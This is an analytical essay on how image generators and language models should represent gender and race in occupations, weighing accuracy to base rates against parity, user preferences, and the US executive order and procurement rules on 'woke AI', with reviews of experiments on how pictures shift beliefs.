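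Participants' choices followed their beliefs about reality, which can be wrong. A user might believe that 20% of American judges are women, when the real share is 34%, and so choose two women out of ten. The model should show her 34% if she wants the truth, but 20% if she wants pictures that look right to her. The experiment could not separate these wishes, because nobody told the participants the real figures and let them choose again.

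For CEOs, male and female participants both wanted the share of men to be about 14 percentage points lower than they had estimated, or roughly 66%. That is three points below the official figure for all American chief executives (69%) and 24 below the figure for the Fortune 500 (90%). Participants thought they were asking for a more equal world, but their preferred share was close to the actual one if all American chief executives are counted.

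Matching users' beliefs can also become circular. If generated pictures influence what people think the world is like, a model that exaggerates will raise users' estimates, and their preferences will then appear to justify the exaggeration. Richter and colleagues leave this feedback for future research. They also tested only gender. The ethnicity of "a terrorist" has no agreed baseline, so if a model followed its users' beliefs about it, nothing would correct the model when those beliefs were prejudices.

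Even an accurate record of preferences would leave out people who did not write the prompt but have an interest in the image, such as the pupils who see a careers poster and the doctors missing from it. People's preference for stereotyped results, which also appears in image search, does not show that those results are harmless. Richter and colleagues themselves say that preferences cannot settle what is ethical, and that people might change their minds after considering the principles behind each option.

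Developers rarely ask users what proportions they want. They collect choices between individual pictures, train a reward model to predict which pictures people will like, and use its scores to filter pictures or adjust the generator. Suppose 60% of people pick the man when shown equally good pictures of a male and a female doctor. A generator adjusted only to win such comparisons would draw a man every time, even though the same people might choose six men and four women if they saw ten doctors together.

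The choices may reflect preferences unrelated to doctors, such as a preference for attractive faces. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that four reward models trained on human choices gave higher scores to more attractive faces. This seems to come from the human choices, since many such models start from CLIP, which did not show the pattern. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) examined gender and ethnicity biases in collections of human choices and how these carry over into reward models. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found that each reward model consistently favoured certain groups when pictures differed mainly in race or gender, and that adjusting generators to score higher made the people they drew more alike. A developer could thus follow users' choices at every step and arrive at modal output, which only 14% of Richter and colleagues'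 participants chose for a group they believed to be mixed.

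## The argument for depicting the world as it is

Users' preferences cannot settle which proportions a model should show, because people may prefer pictures that are inaccurate or unfair. The main argument for the proportional target starts from accuracy instead. It has four premises:

1. People treat what a model produces as evidence about the world.
2. Output whose proportions differ from the real ones therefore gives people false beliefs.
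3. Developers have no special authority to decide what the world should look like.
4. A developer who changes the proportions secretly does something worse than one who changes them openly.

The conclusion is that when a prompt leaves a trait open, outputs should follow the base rate.

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), a White House executive order restricting which language models US federal agencies may buy, makes much of this argument. Its opening section predicts that AI will play a critical role in how Americans learn, consume information and navigate their daily lives, and says that social agendas built into AI models "can distort the quality and accuracy of the output".

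### Whether a picture tells anyone anything

One objection is that a picture of a male judge does not assert that most judges are men, or assert anything at all. *Truthful AI* (2021), a proposal by Owain Evans and colleagues for holding AI systems to standards of truthfulness, concerns verbal statements and defines AI "lies" as "falsehoods that are actively selected for". If a picture asserts nothing, it cannot be a falsehood. Some users seem to think of pictures this way. The participants in the study by Richter and colleagues who wanted to see a typical example were presumably not asking for a false statistic.

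The reply is that people can learn a proportion without anyone asserting it. Someone who has never entered a courtroom still has an idea of who judges are, from films, news photographs and now generated pictures. How far generated pictures change that idea depends on how much weight the viewer gives them, which a simple formula can show:

new estimate = (n₀ · p₀ + k · n · q) / (n₀ + k · n)

Here p₀ is the viewer's earlier estimate of the share of women, and n₀ is the number of real judges that estimate is worth as evidence. The viewer then sees n generated judges, of whom a share q are women. The weight k runs from 0, for a viewer who ignores the generated judges, to 1, for a viewer who counts each one as a real judge.

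Suppose a pupil thinks 30% of American judges are women, based on evidence equivalent to seeing 20 real judges, and then sees 80 AI-generated images of judges. The real share is 34%, but in Bloomberg's test only 3% of the judges Stable Diffusion generated were women.

| Women in the pictures | Estimate if she ignores them | Estimate if each counts for a tenth of a real judge | Estimate if each counts as a real judge |
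|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 30% | 22% | 8% |
| 34% | 30% | 31% | 33% |
| 50% | 30% | 36% | 46% |

If k is zero, the proportions in the pictures cannot mislead her, and the argument from accuracy fails. The value of k surely varies with the use. Van der Linden and colleagues note that design researchers and product teams increasingly work with data from language models. A company that requests 1,000 profiles of American nurses to plan a product is deliberately treating them as a sample, while a novelist who wants a nurse for one scene is not. The argument is therefore much stronger for invented survey respondents than for illustrations, though no study described so far has measured k for either.

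### True to the world or true to the data

Richter and colleagues apply a distinction from *Truthful AI* to images. In their terms, a system is truthful when its output matches facts about the world, and honest when its output matches its own internal representations, which come from its training data.

A model can be faithful to its training data without being truthful about the world. In the earlier example, men hold 80% of the jobs in an occupation, appear in 85% of the training photographs and make up 95% of the output. A truthful model would show 80% men, while a model faithful to its training data would show 85%. If the network associates the occupation with men so strongly that it produces 95% without any further adjustment, the output reflects what the network learned but matches neither the photographs nor the workforce.

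People who defend a skewed model by saying that it only reflects its data are defending its faithfulness to that data. This is the right standard for a historian studying how the web depicts judges, but it doesn't help a pupil who wants to learn about judges themselves. The argument from accuracy therefore doesn't support leaving a skewed model uncorrected.

A language model can be truthful in one answer and misleading in the next. It might correctly state that 34% of American judges are women, then write 100 courtroom stories in which only three of the judges are women. This can happen without anyone intending it, since a developer who trains a model to produce whatever users like best may end up selecting for male doctors every time. *Truthful AI* defines an AI lie by selection rather than motive, so if pictures and stories counted as claims about proportions, such a result would fit the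 definition as well as a deliberate parity rule would.

### Accurate pictures of an unjust world

Many base rates are partly the result of discrimination. Van der Linden and colleagues compared their models with American workforce figures, but they treat those figures as a description, not an ideal, because the labour market reflects historical inequities. They warn that output matching the figures can "naturalize inequities", or make them look normal. If images accurately show few women among judges but give no sign of why, a viewer may wrongly conclude that women are less able or less interested.

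Defenders of base rates can answer that an unjust fact is still a fact, and that anyone who wants to change it needs to know about it. Publishing the size of the pay gap, for example, does not endorse it. But comparing a generated picture to a published figure is not quite fair, because the figure usually comes with a title, a source and some discussion of causes, while a picture of a judge comes with none of these.

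Still, the objection supports the parity target less than it seems to. A picture with equal numbers of male and female judges doesn't explain discrimination either, and a viewer may conclude that there is none. Both pictures omit the cause, but only the proportional one gets the numbers right. Someone who prefers parity therefore needs a reason other than the information the picture conveys, such as a good effect on viewers.

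### Who gets to choose

The executive order forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs. Donald Trump said on the day he signed it that the American people "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). Richter and colleagues express a similar worry more mildly. They see a risk of tension when large technology companies alone make such decisions, and they suspect trying to educate users through generated pictures could provoke a backlash and deepen social divisions.

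Public opinion is less united than Trump suggested, since about a third of the Americans surveyed by Sim and colleagues wanted equal numbers. But the premise about authority is that running an AI company doesn't give anyone a better claim than other people to decide how equal the world should look, and that premise doesn't depend on what the majority wants.

The difficulty with this argument is that leaving a skew alone is also a decision, since no version of a model is free of its developers' choices. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, argues in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026) that bias is inherent in the data and design of every AI system, and that choices about where to get the data directly affect the results. Hickok is writing about political bias in language models, but the point also applies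 to image models. Developers choose the photographs, the captions, the guidance strength and the number of denoising steps, and Roos and colleagues found that the last two alone can change the proportions in the output.

I think this objection succeeds against a developer who claims to have done nothing.

The objection is weaker against a developer who aims for the base rate, because a published statistic is a standard that the developer did not write and that outsiders can check. If a company promises that 34% of the American judges its model depicts will be women, anyone can generate 1,000 judges and count. The company must still choose a country, a year and a job category, but that leaves it much less discretion than if it could pick any ideal it liked.

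Another weakness of the premise is that developers who lack the authority to choose an ideal could let users choose, through a setting or a follow-up question. This is at least as consistent with the premise as a fixed rule, and models would follow base rates only when users express no preference.

### Open and hidden corrections

The order exempts judgments that the user prompted or that are "readily accessible to the end user". It also directs officials to let vendors comply with the neutrality requirement through disclosure, such as publishing the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model).

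The formula above shows why secrecy matters. A pupil who knows that an app always draws equal numbers of men and women can set k to zero and keep her estimate of 30%. If nobody tells her, she may move to 46%. But a notice usually reaches only the person who writes the prompt, so a teacher may read it while the pupils see only a poster on a wall. Hidden amplification also misleads. If a company doesn't disclose that its app draws 3% women, the same pupil's estimate falls to 8%.

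A defender of base rates can reply that no notice reaches everyone, so the default should be the one least likely to mislead people who never see the notice. For viewers who assume that pictures are representative, that default is the base rate. This reply is sound, but it relies on the premise that people treat pictures as evidence. By itself, the objection to secrecy supports only disclosure, so a clearly labelled parity setting would fully answer it.

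### When equal pictures hide exclusion

Some arguments for accuracy come from people whose main concern is equality. Van der Linden and colleagues warn of "diversity washing", by which they mean signalling inclusivity without reflecting real proportions. They take the term from a 2024 accounting paper by Andrew Baker and colleagues. For example, a company where 10% of the engineers are women might fill its recruitment brochure with generated images of engineers, half of them women. Applicants would get a false idea of the workplace, and the managers would look better without having hired anyone.

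Figures in text can have the same effect. Most models in the same audit gave male and female software developers identical salaries, so an analyst who relied on those figures would find no pay gap to investigate. Richter and colleagues call Gemini's images of racially varied German soldiers morally repelling as well as inaccurate, because the Nazi regime killed members of the minorities shown in its uniform.

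This version of the argument is persuasive when output represents a particular company, workforce or historical event, because someone can use it to deny a real exclusion. It has less force for a children's book about an engineer, which doesn't improve any employer's image. Van der Linden and colleagues themselves acknowledge that extra women in high-status professions could be read as aspirational. Correct headcounts also don't guarantee an accurate picture. If half of a hospital's staff are women but nearly all its surgeons are men, a group portrait with equal numbers of men and women can match the overall staff and still hide the difference in their roles.

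### What accuracy requires

The appeal to accuracy comes most often from critics of diversity interventions, but the argument applies to every departure from the base rate, including those that developers never intended. The table shows how the argument applies to some results from earlier audits.

| Group in the output | Share shown (%) | Real share (%) | Change needed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
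| Women among Stable Diffusion's judges | 3 | 34 | +31 |
| Women among Gemini's engineers | 78 | 15 | −63 |
| Women among Gemini's software developers | 85 | 20 | −65 |
| Hispanic people among Gemini's housekeepers | 99.9 | about 52 | −48 |

Critics of "woke AI" have in mind depictions like Gemini's engineers and software developers. The depictions of judges and housekeepers follow familiar stereotypes, and they too would need large corrections to be accurate.

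The models also underrepresent Black workers. For an occupation with a typical share of Black workers, about 11%, van der Linden and colleagues estimate from fitted curves that the share in the output of all four models is below 1%. Their method classes this as "stereotype reduction" because the differences between most occupations shrink, but they describe it as near-erasure. Matching the workforce would require depicting many more Black workers.

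The argument therefore supports a diversity intervention up to the base rate and opposes only what goes beyond. Nor does it follow that a parity rule is always worse than no correction. At 50% women, the judges would be 16 points from reality, compared with 31 points at 3%. In general, if a job has a real share of women *b* and the uncorrected model shows a smaller share *q*, parity is closer to the truth whenever

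b > (50 + q) / 2

with all figures in per cent. For a model that draws only men, the threshold is 25%. Parity would improve the accuracy of such a model's judges, but for a job that is 5% female it would replace an error of 5 points with one of 45. A developer who could choose only between a crude parity rule and the uncorrected model would have to decide job by job.

### The American order on "woke AI"

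The argument from accuracy applies more widely than Trump's order 14319, whose binding terms cover only large language models, defined by their ability to produce natural-language responses. Yet the order's leading example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers. The order calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies in AI, and its description of DEI includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), a White House fact sheet issued with the order, presents it as protection from outputs driven by such ideologies "at the cost of accuracy".

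Agencies may buy only models built according to two "Unbiased AI Principles". Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer truthfully when a user asks for facts or analysis. It must prioritise historical accuracy, science and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable evidence is incomplete or conflicting. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". If a vendor breaks these terms and fails to fix the problem within a reasonable period, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for the cost of removing the model. The order does not regulate sales to anyone else.

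The order's terms apply to deliberate changes much more than to inaccurate proportions. A request for a story about a judge does not seek factual information, so the truth-seeking principle barely applies, and the neutrality principle forbids only judgments that developers encode intentionally. A model that made 97% of its fictional judges men because of its training text would apparently break neither principle. A developer who quietly raised the share of women to 50% might break the neutrality principle, and so might one who raised it to the accurate 34%, if officials regarded that as manipulating representation.

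### From the order to contracts

The order gave officials 120 days, until 20 November 2025, to issue guidance. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) followed on 11 December. The memo repeats the neutrality principle but omits the words "such as DEI". Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, documentation of the model, guidance for users and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. Agencies can also ask for system prompts and the results of bias tests, such as pairs of prompts on political topics. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. For image generators, they need to draw on the guidance only "where practicable". The memo lapses after two years unless the budget office extends it.

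In March 2026, Hickok criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate their own models. She also criticised it for asking agencies to amend existing contracts only as far as practicable, even though most leading developers already had contracts. She objected that agencies kept expanding their use of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, after civil society groups had given the budget office examples of conspiratorial and inflammatory output.

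The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for much of the government, softened its contract terms during 2026. Its spring draft repeated the ban on intentionally encoded partisan or ideological judgments (ExecutiveGov, *GSA Issues Draft AI Contract Terms*). The agency published a revised draft on 17 June (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies still had major objections, including to the "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

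The version that took effect on 19 October drops the ban on partisan judgments and most mentions of those principles. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritise accuracy and objectivity when answering factual questions (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). They have seven days to report any change that materially increases bias in the output. The government may run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend a model at any time.

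FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* quotes Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, who thinks the changes show how unworkable the original requirement was. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried instead that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". Her concern extends the premise about authority to the government. If developers have no special claim to choose an ideal, officials need to justify their own claim to decide what counts as ideological.

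The Pentagon has kept closer to the order's wording. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a memo of 20 October that gives contracting staff templates for writing both principles into solicitations and contracts. Compliance is mandatory, but staff can adapt the wording to the risks of each purchase. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, contractors have 15 business days to respond to a written notice that an output may violate the principles.

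Neither the order nor the budget office's memo specifies a workforce statistic, a margin of error or a test for demographic proportions. A vendor could not tell from either document whether its model would comply if 3% of its fictional judges were women, or if 50% were.

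## The argument for depicting a more equal world

Suppose that 15% of a country's engineers are women, partly because teachers and employers have discouraged other women from applying. A generator that follows the base rate draws 15 women in every 100 engineers. If girls who see these pictures conclude that engineering is for men, few of them will train as engineers, and the share will stay near 15%. On this view, pictures influence the proportions they depict, so a developer who copies those proportions helps to keep the barriers in place, and could weaken them by showing more women.

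This argument rests on three assumptions. The first is that depictions change what people believe and what they aim for; several experiments have tested the effect on beliefs. The second is that generators matter, because they produce vast numbers of pictures, some of which return as training data. The third is that existing imbalances result at least partly from unfair barriers. Few people deny that such barriers exist. *Search Engine Gender Bias*, for instance, cites a United Nations finding that stereotypes still hinder women's access to opportunities in Europe and Central Asia. It is much less certain how much of the imbalance these barriers explain.

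### Image search and estimates of the workforce

The best-known experiment predates image generators. For *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015), Kay, Matuszek and Munson downloaded the top 100 Google Images results for each of a list of American occupations in July 2013. They had three crowd workers label each picture and kept the 45 occupations with reliable labels.

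The results were fairly close to US labour statistics, but they had the same two faults that later audits found in generators. They slightly exaggerated the majority gender's share of each occupation, though the evidence for this was borderline (p = 0.06). They also overrepresented men overall, so an occupation with equal numbers of men and women would have about 45% women in its pictures.

Raters also thought people of an occupation's majority gender looked more professional, competent and trustworthy. Kay and colleagues called an extreme case the "sexy construction worker problem", because many pictures of female construction workers were sexualised caricatures of women who almost certainly did not work in construction. The raters' own prejudices may explain part of the difference in ratings.

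Kay and colleagues then built sets of eight pictures with different mixes of men and women. Participants chose one picture for an imaginary business presentation and rated how well the set matched the occupation. They rated sets with more men higher for male-dominated occupations and sets with more women higher for female-dominated ones. They would have rated all-male and all-female sets similarly for an occupation split equally between men and women, so they preferred the stereotype rather than men in general.

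To measure beliefs, the researchers asked people to estimate the share of women in various occupations. Two weeks later the same people saw one of the altered sets for an occupation and immediately estimated its share again. With every figure in per cent, the fitted result was

second estimate = 7.4 + 0.80 × first estimate + 0.07 × women in the pictures

In their introduction, Kay and colleagues describe this as a shift of about 7% on average, but the 0.07 is a weight on the share of women in the pictures, not a fixed shift of seven percentage points. Replacing eight men with eight women would raise the estimate by seven points, with a plausible range of about 2 to 12, and a smaller change to the pictures would raise it less. At this weight, raising the share of women among Stable Diffusion's judges from 3% to the real 34% would add about 2.2 points to a viewer's estimate, and continuing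 to 50% would add another 1.1, so most of the effect would come from removing the exaggeration.

The same weight gives a rough value for *k*, which is how much each pictured worker counts as evidence compared with a real one. If someone's first estimate rests on the equivalent of 20 real workers, then 0.07 = 8k / (20 + 8k), and *k* is about 0.19. The participants therefore learned from the pictures, but much less than they would have from meeting the same number of people. This value of *k* depends on the assumed 20, and people may trust search results more than they trust generated pictures.

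### Jobs that viewers know little about

Kay and colleagues' participants already knew roughly who did each job, since the real shares explained 72% of the variation in their first estimates. Pictures should have more influence on people who know less about an occupation. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, tested this with four occupations that few Americans know: chandler, draper, peruker (a wig-maker) and lapidary (a gem-cutter).

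Each of 130 participants saw search results that were 90% men for some jobs and 50% men for others, then said whether a man or a woman was more likely to do each job. They answered "a woman" 58% of the time after seeing the equal pictures, up from about 39%, and 31% of the time after the male-dominated ones. The male-dominated pictures made no statistically clear difference, because participants had already assumed that most people in these jobs were men.

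Participants next chose between a male and a female candidate for each job. The published test statistics imply that they picked the woman about 39% of the time after seeing male-dominated pictures and 64% after seeing gender-balanced ones. In a later experiment, pictures that were 70% women made participants favour women.

These effects look much larger than Kay and colleagues' seven points, partly because of how the question was asked. A small change in belief can reverse an answer, since someone who used to think that 45% of perukers were women and now thinks that 55% are will switch from "a man" to "a woman". The hiring choices were also hypothetical, and participants made them straight after seeing the pictures, with almost no other information about the occupation. Real employers usually know more about the job and the candidates.

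Vlasceanu and Amodio searched Google Images for "person" in 37 countries, and later in 52, using each country's main language. The results included more men in countries with greater gender inequality. This suggests that pictures reflect the society around them, but a correlation cannot show that they also shape it.

### Generated faces

Two research teams have run similar tests with output from Stable Diffusion. AlDahoul and colleagues ran four experiments in which they showed Americans six pictures at a time. In the experiment on gender, the pictures were of accountants, mathematicians or tailors. Some participants saw six men, as the unmodified generator would usually draw them, some saw three men and three women from a version the researchers had adjusted, and others saw no pictures. Everyone then estimated the percentage of men in that occupation in the United States. Compared with people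 who saw no pictures, those who saw six men gave higher estimates and those who saw the mixed set gave lower ones.

In the experiment on race, participants estimated what share of chefs, dietitians or journalists are white. Pictures with one person from each of six racial categories lowered the estimates, but pictures of six white people did not raise them significantly. In the other experiments, pictures of six bearded men raised estimates of how many Middle Eastern men have beards, and pictures of six women with covered heads raised estimates of how many Middle Eastern women cover their heads. More varied pictures lowered both estimates.

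Telling participants that the pictures came from AI rather than from an artist made no significant difference. This is evidence against the idea that a simple "made by AI" label would protect viewers. But the label didn't include any information about how the mix of people was chosen, so the result does not show that disclosure is useless.

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested the effect of brief exposure to AI-generated images. White men appeared in 85% of Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers. Participants repeatedly looked at six photographs, of a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. They then saw a series of the generated pictures, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and repeated the task. They chose white men 32.4% of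 the time before seeing the pictures and 38.2% afterward. In a comparison group that saw abstract patterns instead, the share went from 28.4% to 27.3%. The difference between the groups was moderate (0.46 standard deviations).

Only 44% of American financial managers are men of any race, so Glickman and Sharot measured the effect of a large exaggeration. AlDahoul and colleagues likewise compared all-male pictures with pictures showing equal numbers of men and women. These results are good evidence against amplifying existing imbalances, but much weaker evidence on whether parity would have better effects than an accurate mix, because neither experiment on gender or occupation compared the two.

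Another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments even gives some support to accuracy. People estimated the direction of moving dots, and working with an accurate program reduced the average error in their own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, while a biased program made their estimates more biased. The two programs influenced participants about equally, but participants noticed the accurate program's influence more.

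### Three days later

Most of these experiments measured beliefs within minutes, so they don't show whether the effect lasts long enough to keep anyone out of a career such as engineering. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) tested whether the effect lasted longer. They had 423 Americans search Google. One group looked for pictures of occupations, another for written descriptions of occupations in the news, and a control group for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Participants then rated how male or female each occupation seemed, on a scale from −1 to 1.

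On average, the group that searched for pictures gave ratings 0.06 further from neutral than either other group, equivalent to three points on a scale from 0 to 100. Written descriptions had no measurable effect, probably because many did not mention gender. Among people whose chosen description indicated a gender, those who uploaded pictures still gave stronger ratings than those who uploaded text.

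The participants also took an implicit association test, which measures how much faster people pair men with science and women with the liberal arts than the reverse. The picture group showed a stronger association than the control group, and the difference was still detectable three days later. The researchers call this result suggestive because scores on the test were less stable than the explicit ratings. The result also doesn't show how long the change in explicit beliefs lasted. Glickman and Sharot left the question of how long their effect persists to future research.

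In their 2025 work on age, Guilbeault and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 459 participants. People who uploaded a picture of a woman for an occupation estimated its average age to be 5.46 years lower than people who uploaded a picture of a man. But participants chose their own pictures, and someone who already thinks of an occupation as young and female may pick a young woman to represent it. In the control group, people who thought an occupation was mostly female also guessed an average age 2.15 years lower. The corresponding gap was 0.84 years wider among people who had searched for pictures, and this difference is a better estimate of the pictures' effect.

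In the same paper, the control group gave a lower ideal age for new employees in female-dominated occupations, which shows an existing attitude rather than a change caused by pictures. Walsh reports that Delecourt, one of the researchers, thinks such misrepresentations "could be widening gaps in the labor market". None of these experiments observed an actual hiring decision or followed anyone into a career.

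### From beliefs to careers

Research on role models bears more directly on careers. In *Do Counter-stereotypical Female Role Models Impact Women's Occupational Choices?*, Chhaochharia, Du and Niessen-Ruenzi quote the astronaut Sally Ride for the basic idea: "You can't be what you can't see." Olsson and Martiny's 2018 review, *Does Exposure to Counterstereotypical Role Models Influence Girls' and Women's Gender Stereotypes*, describes how this might work. A child notices who does what, learns that some activities are "for girls" or "for boys", and applies the rule to herself. If so, seeing enough women in engineering should change the rule.

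Daughters of mothers who work full time or in male-dominated jobs tend to have less conventional career plans. But such parents may also talk to their daughters differently, which could explain the link. Some studies find no relationship between mothers' jobs and daughters' ambitions, and Olsson and Martiny call the evidence on parents' occupations mixed. Results for programmes that introduce girls to women in science have also been inconsistent.

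An early intervention might reach children before they have firm ideas about gender, but Olsson and Martiny point out that young children may not generalise from one unusual example to another. Older children can generalise, but they may forget or misremember examples that contradict what they already believe.

A generated picture is also a weaker stimulus than a real role model. A girl can ask a visiting engineer how she got her job, or compare their backgrounds, but a picture of an invented engineer can at most suggest that women can be engineers. If meeting real engineers has inconsistent effects on ambitions, we can't assume that pictures have large effects, though people see far more pictures than visiting engineers.

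Small effects could still add up. Kay and colleagues cite cultivation theory, which holds that years of watching television gradually change viewers' ideas of reality. Under the simple formula for *k*, repeated exposure would move estimates further, but only if viewers treated each picture as fresh evidence. Someone who has seen 500 similar pictures may learn almost nothing from the next.

### The loop through the training data

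Generated pictures can also influence later generators, because people post them online, where companies collect pictures to train new models. Glickman and Sharot cited an estimate in 2024 that 15 billion AI-generated images were already in circulation.

A simple calculation shows what this could do. Let *r* be the share of women in newly taken photographs of an occupation, *f* the fraction of each training set that consists of the previous model's output, and *c* the share of women in a model's output divided by their share in its training data. Over many rounds, the share of women in the training set settles at

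s = (1 − f) · r / (1 − f · c)

In the earlier invented example, women appeared in 15% of the training photographs and 5% of the output, so *c* is one third. The table assumes *c* stays the same for every new model.

| Generated pictures in the training set (%) | Women in the training set (%) | Women in the output (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 5 |
| 10 | 14.0 | 4.7 |
| 50 | 9 | 3 |
| 90 | 2.1 | 0.7 |

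The loop makes the skew worse, but only slightly unless generated pictures make up much of the training set. Companies can also filter or rebalance the pictures they collect. If the model does not amplify the skew, *c* is 1 and the share stays at 15%, however many generated pictures enter the training set. A model that always produced equal numbers would raise the share to 18.5% if a tenth of the training pictures were generated.

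The danger of a growing skew is therefore a reason to stop amplification, but it is a reason to prefer parity to accurate proportions only if accurate pictures also discourage women and so reduce *r* itself. That would again be an argument about careers.

New photographs are also a biased starting point. Across 685 occupations, Guilbeault and colleagues (2024) found that the average share of men was about 57.5% in Google Images and 54% in the American workforce. A model that copied such pictures perfectly would still underrepresent women.

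Glickman and Sharot demonstrated part of a feedback loop in the laboratory. Fifty people judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy overall. Exactly half were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. A program trained on their answers labelled the groups "sad" 65% of the time. New participants who saw the program's labels gradually shifted towards them, and by the end they answered "sad" 61% of the time before seeing the program's label. Participants who saw other people's judgements instead showed no such drift.

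However, the program was a classifier, and image generators are not rewarded for favouring the majority answer as classifiers are. The researchers also stopped after one round, without training another program on the participants' new answers.

### When the depiction itself is the wrong

The harms discussed so far depend on changing someone's beliefs or plans. A different argument is that some depictions wrong people regardless of what viewers think afterwards. A picture that turns a female builder into a pin-up makes a joke of women in the trade, even if the viewer knows exactly how many builders are women and never revises that figure. A slur is similarly insulting even if it changes nobody's mind. An experiment that found no effect on beliefs would therefore not refute this argument.

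A generated picture of a builder can demean a group even though the builder isn't a real person, just as a cartoon can demean a group without showing any particular member of it. Even if the program means nothing by the picture, people are responsible for offering the generator and publishing its output. Some theorists go further and treat depictions as part of what gender is. *Gendered affective representations in AI-assisted music videos* (2026) describes media portrayals as helping to create gender roles as well as reflecting them, through conventions such as showing men acting and women being looked at.

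This argument concerns how pictures portray people more than how many of each group they show. A generator could draw equal numbers of male and female builders and still demean every woman it draws. *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems* cites a classic study of advertisements that presented women as childlike and unserious. Media also often show more of women's bodies and less of their faces, so Ulloa, Richter and colleagues (2022), in *Representativeness and face-ism*, measured how much of each person's picture the face takes up.

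The proportions of different groups in a model's pictures matter when nearly everyone shown in a demeaning category comes from one group. AlDahoul and colleagues found no white people among 10,000 SDXL pictures of "a terrorist", and Middle Eastern people were the largest group. Most of SDXL's pictures of a poor person showed Black people. A Middle Eastern or Black person could reasonably object to these pictures without first proving that they had changed anyone's opinion.

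Leaving a group out can be demeaning too. Kay and colleagues quote the view that exclusion from television can imply that people are "unimportant, inconsequential, and powerless". This is persuasive when a group is entirely absent, as Black people were from Gemini's 1,600 pictures of ordinary people, but much less so when a group that makes up 34% of an occupation appears in 34% of the pictures. A defender of parity would have to explain why it is demeaning to show a group as a minority when the proportion is accurate.

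People will disagree about what demeans them. A woman who wears a headscarf may welcome a picture of someone dressed like her and object only when every Middle Eastern woman is depicted the same way. The argument gives developers a strong reason to remove caricatures and insulting associations, but it is little help in deciding whether 34% or 50% of the judges depicted should be women.

### Learning that the world is more equal than it is

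If pictures change beliefs, pictures of an equal world can create false beliefs. Kay and colleagues' formula gives the share of women in the pictures the same weight whether that share is too low, accurate or too high. After Vlasceanu and Amodio's participants saw equal numbers of men and women, 58% of their answers, rather than half, named a woman as the more likely worker.

AlDahoul and colleagues say that their equal pictures reduced bias, but in the gender experiment this means that people gave lower estimates of the share of men. A lower estimate is more accurate only if it is closer to the real share. If 75% of an occupation's workers are men, a viewer whose estimate falls from 75% to 65% has become less accurate.

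Such errors could hurt the people equal pictures are meant to help. A voter who thinks half of judges are women may see no need to look into how judges get their jobs, and diversity washing exploits the same mistake.

Defenders of parity can reply that believing women can be judges is different from believing half of judges are women. A girl choosing a career can benefit from the first belief without holding the second. If pictures could strengthen only the first, they would encourage her without misleading her. The experiments on occupations mostly asked who does a job, or how many do, so their results cannot separate the two beliefs. An experiment could separate them by showing girls pictures with equal numbers of women and men in an occupation, with and without the real proportion stated, then measuring both their interest in the occupation and their estimates of how many women work in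 it.

Until someone does that, neither side can assume that only the effect it cares about is large. If a set of pictures moves beliefs by one or two points, pictures of a more equal world will not deceive many people badly, but they may not inspire many either.

### Which more equal world

Anyone who wants pictures to show a better world has to say what that world looks like. Kay and colleagues describe three possible designs for image search: one would exaggerate stereotypes, one would match the gender split in the workforce, and one would balance the genders. They expect balanced results to get lower ratings at first, though ratings might recover as viewers' expectations changed. They decline to choose between the designs.

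Equal numbers are the simplest ideal, but they are not the same as fair opportunity, because men and women might still choose some occupations at different rates if every barrier disappeared. *Search Engine Gender Bias* cites research that found that the quality of a person's first job depends largely on effort, but that circumstances such as gender influence how much effort people make. This makes it hard to say how much of a difference in outcomes is unfair.

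People's current preferences cannot settle what share of engineers would be women if opportunity were fair. Proponents of equal depictions argue that existing pictures have shaped those preferences. If they are right, some women who say they do not want to be engineers might have wanted to in a fairer world, and nobody knows how many.

If discrimination has kept women out of an occupation, their fair share of its jobs would probably be higher than today's, but it can be harder to tell how much higher. Suppose women now hold 20% of the jobs. Showing them in 50% is closer to the fair share than showing them in 20% only if the fair share is above 35%. The same reasoning applies to men in nursing, though Olsson and Martiny note that researchers have paid far less attention to men in jobs held mainly by women.

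The choice is harder for race than for gender, because men and women are each about half of the population and equal numbers therefore match it. AlDahoul and colleagues' adjusted generator aims for equal shares of six racial categories, about 17% each. In a country where one of these groups makes up 2% of the population, fair hiring would normally produce a share near 2%. A developer would need population shares to show fairness and equal shares to make every group equally visible.

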